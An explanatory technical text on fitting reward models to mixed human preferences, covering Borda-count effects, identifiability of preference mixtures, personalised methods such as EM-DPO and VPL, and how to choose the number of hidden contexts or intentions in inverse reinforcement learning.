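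Suppose a chatbot can give a brief, a medium or a long answer. On 60% of occasions the judge is in a hurry and ranks them brief, medium, long. On the other 40% the judge has time and ranks them medium, long, brief. With every pair compared equally often, the answers do as follows:

| Answer | Beats brief | Beats medium | Beats long | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.00 |
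| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers the brief answer to each of the others, yet the fitted model gives the medium answer the highest reward. It predicts that 58% of judgements will favour medium over brief, but the true figure is 40%.

The reason lies in how maximum likelihood balances the errors. Let $p(a,b)$ be the observed share of judgements that favour $a$ over $b$. At the best fit, raising or lowering the reward of any one option can't improve the likelihood, which requires

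$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b).$$

The model therefore reproduces each option's average success rate, but not necessarily its result against each rival. The model predicts a higher average for an option with a higher reward, so the rewards must rank the options by their average success in the data. Voting theorists call that average the Borda count, up to a change of scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rewards always rank options by Borda count if the reward model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited.

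The medium answer may be a reasonable choice, since no judge ranks it last. But the ranking also depends on which answers the developers happened to collect, which is a bigger problem. If long answers make up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, and brief and medium ones are equally common, the brief answer ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show the same dependence in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. In one of their examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

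They also found the effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The researchers estimated a reward for each of three political groups and used those rewards to compute the Borda count. The option with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group, and moderately changing how often each option appeared changed the winner. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward across people. But using that average requires assuming that a unit of reward means the same in every group, which is a convention, as it was for the commuter's late and ordinary mornings.

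Comparisons also provide little information about how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority needs that information badly. The fitted reward follows the majority's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons with a hidden context, however many comparisons it has. Recovery is possible when the context shifts the reward of every option by independent noise of the same kind. The summary of *The Sign Estimator*, a more recent paper, likewise reports that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

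Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm:

| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
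| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of rewards, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their own remedy, which estimates a distribution of possible rewards for each answer. A cautious system can then score an answer by the low end of its range. The share of variation that the answers explained was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected that something was missing. A wide range shows that judgements of an answer conflict, but not which judge or situation goes with which reward.

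### Two populations that give the same answers

Pairwise answers may not be enough to recover the separate rewards, because different combinations of rewards can produce the same pattern of answers. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) describes two different mixtures over four options that no pairwise or three-way comparison can tell apart.

Let the options be four answers to a factual question: $a$ is accurate and brief, $b$ accurate and long, $c$ inaccurate and brief, and $d$ inaccurate and long. Each population consists of two equal groups with strict rankings:

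| | One half ranks them | The other half ranks them |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | $a, b, c, d$ | $b, a, d, c$ |
| Population 2 | $b, a, c, d$ | $a, b, d, c$ |

In population 1, half the people always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones. In population 2, half prefer long answers when they are accurate and short ones when they are wrong, and the other half prefer the reverse. Yet the pairwise preferences are the same in both populations. Everyone prefers the accurate answers, $a$ and $b$, to the inaccurate ones, $c$ and $d$, while half prefer $a$ to $b$ and half prefer $c$ to $d$. Ranking three options at a time doesn't distinguish the populations either. If we leave out $d$, half of each population ranks the rest $a, b, c$ and half ranks them $b, a, c$, and the two populations also match if we leave out any other option.

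The difference matters to a chatbot that adapts to its user. A user who prefers the brief accurate answer also prefers the brief inaccurate one in population 1, but not in population 2. One person's answers to both questions would show which population is the real one, but each comparison comes from a different person.

### When are three options enough?

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a seemingly contradictory conclusion, that one three-way choice per person is enough to recover the mix of rewards in a population. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with weights $\theta$ that vary by person.

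Pairwise comparisons cannot always identify the mix of preferences in a population. Suppose half the population has reward weights $\theta$ and the other half has the mirror image, $-\theta$. Since $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, the two halves cancel, and every comparison comes out at 50% whatever $\theta$ is. A population with no preferences gives the same result. Mirror-image groups within any larger population cancel in the same way, so pairwise comparisons reveal at most how much more common each reward is than its opposite.

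Adding a third option can reveal differences that cancel out in pairwise choices. Take three answers that differ only in length, with feature values of −1, 0 and 1. People who don't care about length pick the middle one a third of the time. If half the people have a weight of 2 on length and the other half a weight of −2, one group mostly picks the longest answer and the other the shortest, so the middle answer gets only 12% of the choices. More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by econometricians under which three-way choices determine the whole distribution of $\theta$.

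Oh and Shah's example is consistent with that theorem, although both concern unlinked answers, with one choice from each person. Their example has four fixed options and people who never deviate from their rankings. The theorem requires features that the analyst can vary continuously, until two options are almost identical, and people whose choices follow the logistic formula with finite weights. When two options barely differ, even people with strong preferences choose nearly at random. How quickly their choices become predictable as the options grow more different gives information about how strong their preferences are. The theorem also requires that the options a person sees be unrelated to that person's values. A chatbot that already adapts its answers to each user would violate this requirement.

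Unlinked pairs can also be enough if we assume more about the groups. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are exactly two Bradley–Terry groups and at least five options, pairs determine both groups' rewards except in a negligible set of cases. Four options are too few because they give only six observable pairs for seven unknowns, which are three reward differences for each group and the size of the first group. Five options give ten pairs for nine unknowns. *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Tang, 2020) had already proved a similar result for data that include larger choice sets.

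| Each person supplies | The analyst assumes | Can the data reveal the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise or three-way comparison | Two groups with strict rankings of four options | Not in Oh and Shah's example |
| One pair | Any mix of linear rewards | No |
| One pair | Exactly two Bradley–Terry groups, five or more options | Almost always |
| One three-way choice | Any mix of linear rewards, freely varying features | Yes |
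| Several pairs, known to be from the same person | A limited number of clearly different groups | Yes |

The last row is Oh and Shah's own positive result. Their algorithm for this case needs an amount of data that grows polynomially with the number of options and groups. Chidambaram and colleagues note that if a person answers enough varied pairs, an analyst can estimate that person's weights without using groups. But the number of pairs must grow with the number of features, and a language model's reward has a great many features.

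Something that is "almost always" possible may still take a great deal of data. Suppose people in the two populations above make occasional mistakes, and that accuracy is worth 5 units of reward and their preferred length is worth 2. They then choose the brief accurate answer over the brief inaccurate one in 99.3% of judgements in population 1 and 97.6% in population 2. An analyst would need a few hundred of these judgements to favour the right population by 20 to 1, and would have to trust that the logistic formula is exact far out in its tail. If each person instead answers both questions about length, the two answers agree 79% of the time in population 1 and 21% in population 2, so about four people would provide the same evidence. The commuter's three choices on one morning had the same advantage over single choices on three mornings.

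### Is disagreement a difference in values?

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish between three explanations for an even split: everyone is unsure, the population is divided into firm camps, or people have no preference and pick at random because they have to choose. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise the chatbot in the second and ask a better question in the third.

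Two changes to the questionnaire solve the problem. An "I can't say" button measures the share of people without a preference. Asking some people the same question twice measures the lasting disagreement, through a simple identity:

$$D_{\text{different people}}-D_{\text{same person}}=\tfrac12\,\tau.$$

Each $D$ is the probability that two answers disagree, and $\tau$ is the variance between people in their average answer, with the answers coded +1 and −1. If two equal groups favor opposite answers and members give their group's answer 90% of the time, two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time and one person disagrees with themselves 18% of the time, so $\tau$ is 0.64. Saravanan and colleagues checked the results only on simulated data built to match their theorems. In those simulations, a rule that used only the anonymous answers chose the right response about as often as random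 guessing, and identifying all three cases reliably required both changes.

Under the identity, a judge's type is whatever stays fixed between the two times they are asked. If the judge was in a hurry the first time and relaxed the second, a change in their answer caused by the situation counts as noise. If a hurried judge is asked twice in one sitting, the hurry counts as part of their type.

Knowing which answers came from the same user helps even when a developer wants one chatbot for everybody. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each judgement with another by the same user allows an approximate correction that moves DPO towards the average reward. If every type of user answers every question, they can construct a training objective that reaches the right policy exactly, but it uses only the questions on which all types agree. They prove that no objective with this guarantee can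 use the other questions, so a developer who wants to learn from the disagreements has to fit a separate reward for each type.

### Sorting annotators into groups

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which uses EM to cluster people instead of trajectories. It keeps $K$ copies of a language model, one for each group, and retrains each copy by DPO, weighting each person's answers by the probability that the person belongs to that group.

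They tested it on simulated people with three personalities, the second the exact opposite of the first. Each person gave one answer, so the algorithm couldn't use agreement between a person's answers. The figures are the share of comparisons that the best copy for each personality predicted correctly:

| Method | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
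| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

When results are weighted by group size, EM-DPO on pairs scored 58%, no better than a single model. Using three-way choices raised this to 60%, which supports the theory, but using the known groups gave 74%. The larger dataset behind the last row may explain part of the remaining gap. Identifiability guarantees success only in the limit of unlimited data, and this experiment was far from that limit.

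Their other test used simulated people based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 1,500 people for training and 32 questions each. EM-DPO predicted 74.2% of choices correctly on average, against 73.9% for a single model and 74.8% for models given the countries. So most of what could be predicted didn't depend on the country. The researchers emphasise the gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers, which was wider for EM-DPO than even for the models given the countries. They suggest that EM-DPO found structure within the countries. But a wider gap without better accuracy may only mean that EM-DPO's models were more confident.

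In EM-DPO, the analyst chooses the number of groups, $K$, and the experiments don't show that the method can discover it. The results for the simulated personalities list four groups where the truth was three. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) infers the number from the data, using the Dirichlet-process idea that Choi and Kim used for trajectories. In a Mallows model, each group has a central ranking, and other rankings become less likely the more they differ from it. On a reduced version of the MovieLens film ratings, the method found two groups, where the usual way of choosing $K$ gave an ambiguous answer. It predicted held-out preferences with an average probability of 0.68, the same as an ordinary mixture with $K$ fixed at two. Two models with two groups each should predict about equally well, so this result doesn't show that the groups correspond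 to real kinds of viewer.

### Inferring a user's context from a few answers

People may not fall into groups at all. In Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, each user has a hidden vector $z$, which can vary continuously. One network, the encoder, reads a handful of the user's comparisons $D$ and estimates a distribution $q(z\mid D)$. Another computes the reward $r(s,z)$ of an answer $s$ for that user. Training maximises

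$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\big[\log \Pr(s_A\succ s_B\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $s_A$ is the answer that the user chose. The first term favours a $z$ that predicts the user's choices. The second charges for every departure from a common starting distribution $p(z)$, so the encoder should give a user an unusual $z$ only if that improves prediction enough.

The VPL method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly for two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, while a single reward for both users predicted 49.8%. With four users, each judging by a different attribute, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The single reward could not beat chance in the two-user test because the researchers had removed every comparison on which the users agreed, so any fixed ranking was right for one user and wrong for the other. The experiment shows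 that two to eight answers can be enough to identify which of two known criteria a user applies, but not whether ordinary users differ in this way. In simulated robot tasks, VPL reached the same performance with half as many questions when it chose them itself, favouring those on which users differ.

The inferred rewards had very different scales for different users, which made it hard to train one policy on all of them. Poddar and colleagues replaced each answer's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other answers in the data. This is again a Borda count, but computed within one user. Like other rescalings to the range from 0 to 1, it assumes that the stakes are equal for all users.

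*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL can stop using $z$. With few answers per user and a powerful reward network, the encoder may give everyone much the same $z$, and the model falls back to a single reward. To counter this, Kim and Kim pair each real annotator with an invented one who always gives the opposite answer, and train the encoder to treat the two as mirror images. This reduced the collapse and improved prediction in their experiments. Unlike EM, which can return too many rewards, VPL can return one when there are several, so an analyst who gets a single reward from VPL can't conclude that the users agreed.

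*P-GenRM* (2026), in its review of personalised reward models, describes an intermediate approach that treats each user as a blend of a few prototypes. The system learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons and can then estimate a new user's blend from only a few of that user's answers.

### Reward models that read the context

All these methods treat the hidden variable as a property of the user. A person who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home would get a single compromise, unless the system kept the two sets of answers apart. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the mixture depend on the prompt instead:

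$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

A small network, the router, produces the weights $w_k(x)$, so different rewards can apply to a medical question and a request for a poem. The researchers set $K$ by hand and trained on ordinary unlinked pairs, including 23,500 built from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on several criteria. They did not train on the pairs where all the criteria agreed.

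Shen and colleagues prove that when the population is mixed, a single Bradley–Terry reward has an error that no amount of flexibility can remove. The error comes largely from not knowing which group a judge belongs to, so a mixture has it too until it has some evidence about the judge. If each prompt comes with only two answers, a flexible single reward can match any split of opinion exactly, so a mixture can't fit the data better. The observed percentages can be inconsistent with a single score only when the same prompt has three or more answers, like the brief, medium and long ones.

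The method therefore depends on its other stage, in which the router also takes as input an instruction or facts about the user. For each new comparison, the method multiplies each reward's weight by the probability of the user's choice under that reward, raised to a power. When the power is one, this is Bayes' rule, as in EM's expectation step. The router then learns to predict the updated weights from the context, so it can choose suitable rewards for a new request before the user has made any comparisons. Shen and colleagues report that the method matched fully supervised methods while using only a few labelled contexts.

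A developer can also give the reward model a written description of the context along with the prompt. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) includes written user profiles. One profile describes a person who wants precise, factual answers without "unnecessary fluff" and cares more about technical accuracy than creativity. According to Shen and colleagues, reward models trained on data with such detailed contexts generalise better to individual preferences, but writing the contexts takes a lot of work.

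The profile is like a verbal version of $z$, since it describes what the user values, as inferred from the answers they selected. The user can read and correct it, but, like "Stay away from the laptop", it comes close to stating the reward outright. To learn how a situation changes what someone wants, a developer would need to give the model only the situation, such as "ten minutes before a meeting", and have the same person compare the same answers in that situation and in others.

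## How many contexts can a dataset support?

EM returns as many rewards as the analyst asks for. Adding a context cannot worsen the best achievable fit, because the model can leave the new context unused. The analyst therefore needs a rule for how much the fit must improve to justify another context.

How much a wrong K matters depends on the purpose of the model. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, discuss the type of model that HIQL uses for switches between intentions. An economist can forecast share prices with such a model without believing that the market really has three states. But a biologist who reports that a mouse has three goals is making a claim about the mouse, so an extra state is a mistake even if it improves the model's predictions.

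### Scores and tests

The most common rule is to choose the K with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log n.$$

Here $L$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach, $p$ is its number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. The formula approximates how probable it is that each candidate model is the true one, so it assumes that one of them is. An extra context with $q$ parameters lowers the BIC if it raises the average log-likelihood per observation by more than

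$$\frac{q\log n}{2n}.$$

This threshold falls towards zero as $n$ grows. Any lasting improvement, however small, will eventually pay for another context.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces $\log n$ with 2 and is designed to select a model that predicts well, rather than to identify the true model. A model's log-likelihood is higher on its training data than on new data, by about one unit per parameter in large samples, and AIC corrects for this. Held-out log-likelihood measures prediction directly and agrees with AIC in large samples. Pohle and colleagues cite simulations in which held-out log-likelihood was no better than BIC at finding a suitable number of states.

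A likelihood-ratio test checks whether going from K groups to K+1 improves the fit by more than chance would. In ordinary problems, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a known distribution. This fails for mixtures because the standard theory doesn't hold when the data can't determine a parameter. A two-context model of the commuter becomes a one-context model if both contexts have the same probability of the fast road, and then the share of late mornings could be anything. It also becomes a one-context model if one context never occurs, and then the probability of the fast road in that context could be anything.

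Hao and Kasahara (2023), in *Testing the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Normal Regression Models*, derive a test for the number of groups in data with several observations per person or firm, and simulate the distribution it requires. An analyst can then test one group against two, two against three, and so on until the improvement is no longer significant. In a later version, *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025), they prove that BIC also selects the right number of groups in such models as the data grow, while AIC does not. Both results assume that the analyst has the right model of each group.

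### A habit that looks like a context

Suppose the commuter has no hidden context and takes the fast road half the time, but out of mild habit repeats their previous choice with probability 0.6 at the second and third junctions of each trip. All three choices are then the same on 36% of mornings, compared with 25% if they were independent.

A model without habits can explain the extra agreement only by adding a context. Its best fit has two equally common kinds of morning, on which the commuter takes the fast road with probability 0.69 and 0.31. This reproduces the number of fast choices per morning exactly and raises the log-likelihood by 0.030 per morning. The second context adds two parameters, its probability of the fast road and its share of mornings, so BIC favors it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $\log(n)/n$ per morning. With 100 mornings this threshold is 0.046,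 and BIC will usually keep one context. With 200 it is 0.026, and BIC will usually choose two, which is wrong.

Pohle and colleagues describe the same effect in models of animal movement, where extra states "mop up" whatever the model leaves out. They simulated seven complications:

- outliers
- the wrong shape of distribution within a state
- changes over time
- differences between individuals
- states that last a typical length of time instead of ending at random
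- switches that depend on the last two states
- observations that depend on each other within a state, as the commuter's do

AIC and BIC tended to select too many states. Most of these complications probably also apply to the mice in the labyrinth. For example, the 90-second wait between drinks gives visits to the port a rhythm that a memoryless switching model can't represent.

Another score, the integrated completed likelihood, favours models that assign each observation clearly to one state. It was much less prone to adding states, but it can select too few when the true states overlap, as they would if two goals shared a road.

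Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2024), in *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, start with more states than they expect to need and maximise the log-likelihood with two extra terms:

$$\log L + C\sum_j\log\pi_j-\sum_j p_\lambda(\eta_j).$$

The number $\pi_j$ is the share of time the animal spends in state $j$. Its logarithm falls steeply near zero, which discourages states that the animal rarely enters. The last term penalises small gaps $\eta_j$ between neighbouring states, so near-duplicates merge. In simulations where the fitted model left out some of the structure in the data, this method was better than AIC and BIC at identifying the correct number of states.

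No single rule will suit every dataset, and this one needs changes before it can work for rewards. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping produce the same behaviour, so an analyst would have to measure the gap between policies rather than between rewards.

### More data, more groups

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that this problem gets worse without limit. They consider an analyst who treats K as unknown and starts with some probability on every positive whole number. If the model of each group is exactly right, earlier theorems show that the analyst's beliefs settle on the true K. But if it is even slightly wrong, then for every fixed number $k$,

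$$\Pr(K=k\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

The proof has two parts. First, as the data grow, the analyst's beliefs concentrate on mixtures that are very close to the true distribution. Second, mixtures with at most $k$ groups can't get arbitrarily close to it. If they could, one of them would match it exactly, and the theorem assumes that none does. For any $k$, enough data will therefore rule out every mixture with at most $k$ groups, leaving only mixtures that use more groups to approximate the true distribution.

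Cai and colleagues checked this on samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the true groups had the bell-shaped distribution that the model assumed, the estimated number of groups converged to the true number. When the groups had a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimate kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when only 1% of the points came from a distribution of the wrong shape. With gene measurements from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells but exceeded it in larger samples.

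Setting an upper limit on K, the number of groups, doesn't solve the problem, because with enough data the estimate typically settles at that limit.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that observations are independent, which rules out the steps of a switching model, and that the data can identify the mixture. Short records also limit K. With three choices each morning, two contexts can match anything that more contexts could produce (the other side of the $2M-1$ condition). This limit rises with the length of the record and has little effect on a 500-step run. The habitual commuter shows that the mechanism also works on discrete choices.

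### Priors that keep adding groups

Choi and Kim's method and several later ones use a Dirichlet process to avoid choosing K. Miller and Harrison (2013) prove in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that its estimate of the number of groups doesn't converge to the true number when the data come from a finite mixture, even if the model of each group is right. The result covers essentially all families of discrete distributions, so it also applies to models of discrete choices. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), by the same authors, shows that when the data come from a single normal distribution, the estimated probability that there is only one group goes to zero. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the inconsistency result.

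Suppose 100 mornings all belong together and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ is 1. Under the Dirichlet process, the odds of putting one particular morning in its own group, rather than keeping all 100 together, are 1 to 99. But any of the 100 mornings could be the one split off, so the combined odds are about even. With 10,000 mornings, each split is a hundred times less likely, but there are a hundred times as many possible splits, so the combined odds stay about even. The data do little to rule out these splits, because a group that contains only one morning can fit it quite well.

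The same prior implies an average of about 5 groups among 100 demonstrations, 7 among 1,000 and 10 among 10,000, before any data are observed. Most of these groups are tiny. The single Mario trajectory that got its own group may be an example.

Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, recommend choosing a prior for K directly. K then doesn't grow with the sample, and the prior favours groups of broadly similar size. They show that most of the algorithms for Dirichlet processes also work with this prior, so switching to it takes little work. They also warn that the number of groups is meaningful only to the extent that the model of each group is right, an assumption that Cai and colleagues later examined.

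### How much does it matter in practice?

These theorems describe what happens with unlimited data. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, tested samples of realistic size. They simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 points from four groups. Given the right model of each group, the Dirichlet process tended to find a few small extra groups. Like Choi and Kim's method, it returns thousands of possible groupings, which an analyst usually reduces to one representative grouping. Two ways of doing this gave exactly four groups in all 50 datasets, but some other popular ways gave far too many.

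Using the wrong model for the groups caused larger errors. When the model couldn't represent correlations between the two measurements, even the best summaries usually had seven groups, because they split one true group into four and left the others roughly intact. On 3,005 mouse cells of seven known types, a flexible model produced eight groups, while a simpler one produced 16 with a prior on K and 18 with a Dirichlet process.

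Chaumeny and colleagues suggest that such results are often still interpretable, since the extra groups mostly subdivide real ones. But the flexible model scored about 0.38 and the simpler one about 0.34, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the known cell types and 0 means chance. The simpler model therefore did only slightly worse, but neither recovered the cell types well.

Splitting a real goal into pieces is fairly harmless if the model only has to predict behaviour, as with the spare copies in the puddle grid. It is a more serious problem if the model is used to support a claim about situational values, because each piece looks like a separate value with its own circumstances. Each piece's reward is also less certain because it is estimated from fewer choices.

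### How many intentions can the labyrinth support?

The mouse labyrinth shows how strongly BIC's answer depends on the length of the recording. It has 127 places with four possible actions in each. The four probabilities in a place sum to one, so each further intention adds $127\times 3=381$ free numbers and pays for itself if it gains more than

$$\frac{381\log n}{2n}$$

per decision. For the 4,000 or so decisions in the short trips that DIRL and HIQL used, the threshold is 0.395. Sheng and colleagues trained PRISM on about 95,200 decisions at a time, four-fifths of the uncut runs, and there the threshold is only 0.023.

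They report PRISM's log-likelihood for one to six intentions. The table shows how much each further intention gained on the training data, and how many decisions BIC would need to accept that gain. The last column counts all 508 reward values instead of the 381 that affect behaviour. (The thresholds and the two right-hand columns are the author's own calculation, not Sheng and colleagues'.)

| Intention added | Gain per decision | Decisions needed, 381 parameters | Decisions needed, 508 parameters |
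|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.114 | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| Third | 0.117 | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| Fourth | 0.056 | 36,000 | 49,000 |
| Fifth | 0.044 | 46,000 | 64,000 |
| Sixth | 0.025 | 86,000 | 118,000 |

If the gains stayed the same in smaller samples, an analyst with 30,000 decisions would report three intentions, and one with 40,000 decisions from the same mice would report four. With all 95,200 decisions, BIC selects six, the largest number that Sheng and colleagues tried. If we count 508 parameters, BIC selects five, but it would select six with about a quarter more data.

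The calculation assumes that successive moves are independent given the mouse's location and intention. They probably aren't, because a mouse running down a corridor makes several moves that amount to one decision. If ten recorded moves carried only as much information as one independent move, the threshold would be 0.183 and BIC would keep a single intention. The data could therefore support anywhere from one to six intentions, depending on how much independent information the moves carry, which nobody has measured.

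The calculation also leaves out the roughly 50,000 parameters of PRISM's recurrent network. If BIC penalized all of them when the model goes from one intention to two, no possible improvement in fit could offset the penalty. BIC's formula isn't suited to large neural networks, so the table is a better guide to how the number of supported intentions grows with the amount of data than to the number itself.

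On the short trips, Zhu and colleagues found that BIC preferred two intentions, even though the threshold is high for so few decisions. If they counted parameters in a similar way, the second intention must have improved the fit much more there than in the uncut runs. That is plausible, because the selected trips follow similar routes and many go first to the water and then home.

Held-out likelihood doesn't set a limit here either. PRISM's score on held-out runs rose from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three, −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. The gains get smaller but don't stop, although Sheng and colleagues see a plateau from four onwards and use it to support their choice of three. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the rise, because the training and held-out scores never differ by more than 0.01, so whatever the extra intentions capture is also present in the held-out runs.

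### Can the network see the answer?

PRISM's held-out score may be partly due to leakage, because the network's input includes the current action. Sheng and colleagues do not describe delaying that action by a step.

Letting the network see the choice it is scored on would inflate the score more as K, the number of intentions, grows. For example, if a commuter chooses between a fast road and a slow road by tossing a coin, a forecast made without seeing the choice can't give it a probability above one half on average. But with two intentions, one that always takes the fast road and one that always takes the slow road, a network that sees the choice can pick the matching intention every time. The score is then perfect, even though the commuter has no goals that favour either road. With four actions, four intentions would be enough. Cross-validation can't detect the problem, because the network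 sees the choices in the held-out data too.

The most telling evidence comes from BridgeData V2, the other real dataset Sheng and colleagues used, which records people operating a robot arm by remote control. They reduced the camera images to 2,048 states and the arm's movements to 32 actions. The held-out log-likelihood rose steadily with K.

An honest model can gain only so much from knowing which of K intentions is active. On average the gain is at most $\log K$ per decision. It reaches that limit only if the model is certain of the intention, all the intentions are equally common in each state, and no two of them ever lead to the same action there. The last two columns are again the author's own calculation:

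| Intentions | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain over one intention | $\log K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.52 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The gains are close to the limit for every K. The limit assumes that the single reward fits as well as possible, so a small excess like the one at K = 2 can occur. If the network predicted the intention without seeing the action, gains this large would mean that it almost always predicted the operator's goal correctly and that different goals almost never led to the same movement. A network that sees the action can achieve similar gains much more easily, by dividing the likely actions in each state into K sets of about equal probability and assigning one set to each intention.

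This pattern is strong evidence, though not proof, that most of the improvement comes from seeing the action. In the labyrinth, the second intention gained only 0.11, far below the limit of 0.69. Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid switching there but not in the robot data, and the penalty makes it harder for the network to change intention with every action. Giving the network the previous action instead of the current one would settle the question.

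For the robot data, Sheng and colleagues chose four intentions because the segments were easy to interpret. They named them approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. With five or more, the segments became very short and the added intentions captured brief adjustments of the gripper. The four phases are recognisable and appear consistently with different objects. But "grasp" means that the gripper is closing, which is already part of the recorded action, so a network that takes the action as input could find this phase without inferring a goal. Also, if an analyst chooses the number of intentions because the groups are easy to name, the names aren't evidence that the groups are real.

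### A procedure for choosing K

A better approach is to find out how much an extra intention would appear to gain if the agent had only one reward. Hao and Kasahara's simulated test uses this idea for regression models, and an analyst can do something similar with any IRL method:

1. Fit a single reward to the real data.
2. Use it to simulate 99 datasets with the same number of animals, the same number of runs and the same run lengths.
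3. Fit one intention and then two to every dataset, real and simulated, with the same number of random starts, and record the gain in held-out likelihood.
4. Keep the second intention only if the real gain is larger than nearly all the simulated ones. If it beats all 99, a single reward would produce such a result about 1% of the time.

The analyst can then simulate from the two-intention fit to test for a third, and so on. PRISM takes about five minutes to fit the labyrinth data on a laptop, so 99 refits would take around eight hours. This check doesn't require counting parameters or assuming that decisions are independent. It would also detect a network whose inputs include what it is supposed to predict, because two intentions would appear to beat one even in data simulated with only one.

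The simulated agent should be as realistic as possible in every respect except the number of rewards. An analyst who compared the habitual commuter with a simulated commuter who makes each choice independently would wrongly accept a second context. If the simulated commuter also repeated 60% of their choices, the simulated gains would be about as large as the real one, and the second context would no longer be needed. For the mice, the simulation should include differences between individuals, a tendency to keep moving in the same direction and the 90-second wait at the port.

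Groups that pass should also reappear when the analyst refits the model to ten mice drawn with replacement from the original ten. Resampling single steps would break up the runs, and resampling runs instead of mice could hide the fact that a group comes from one unusual mouse. The analyst should match groups between fits by their policies, not their rewards.

Resampling is good at catching groups that reflect chance, but a group that compensates for a flaw in the model will reappear every time. Refitting the model to a quarter, half and all of the data helps to catch this second kind. If the chosen K keeps rising as the data grows, as it did with the mouse brain cells, the model of each group is probably wrong. K could also rise because rare goals only become visible in longer recordings, so the analyst should check whether the new groups split old ones or describe behaviour that the old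 ones missed.

Each group also needs enough data to estimate its reward. Zhu and colleagues faced this limit in the spout task when deciding how many of a mouse's past choices to include in each state. Including three gives 64 states with about 87 observed choices each, while including five gives 1,024 states with about five each. Predictions got worse when states included more than three past choices. Adding intentions divides the data further, so with 64 states, three intentions leave an average of 29 observed choices per state for each intention.

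With two intentions, the short labyrinth trips provide about 16 decisions per intention at each place, enough to estimate a probability near one half to within about 12 percentage points. With six intentions, PRISM's training data provide about 125, which reduces the margin to about 4 points. These are averages, and a rarely used intention will have far fewer decisions in a rarely visited place. An analyst can add up the inferred probabilities $w_t(i)$ for each intention at each place and leave the reward blank where the total is too small.

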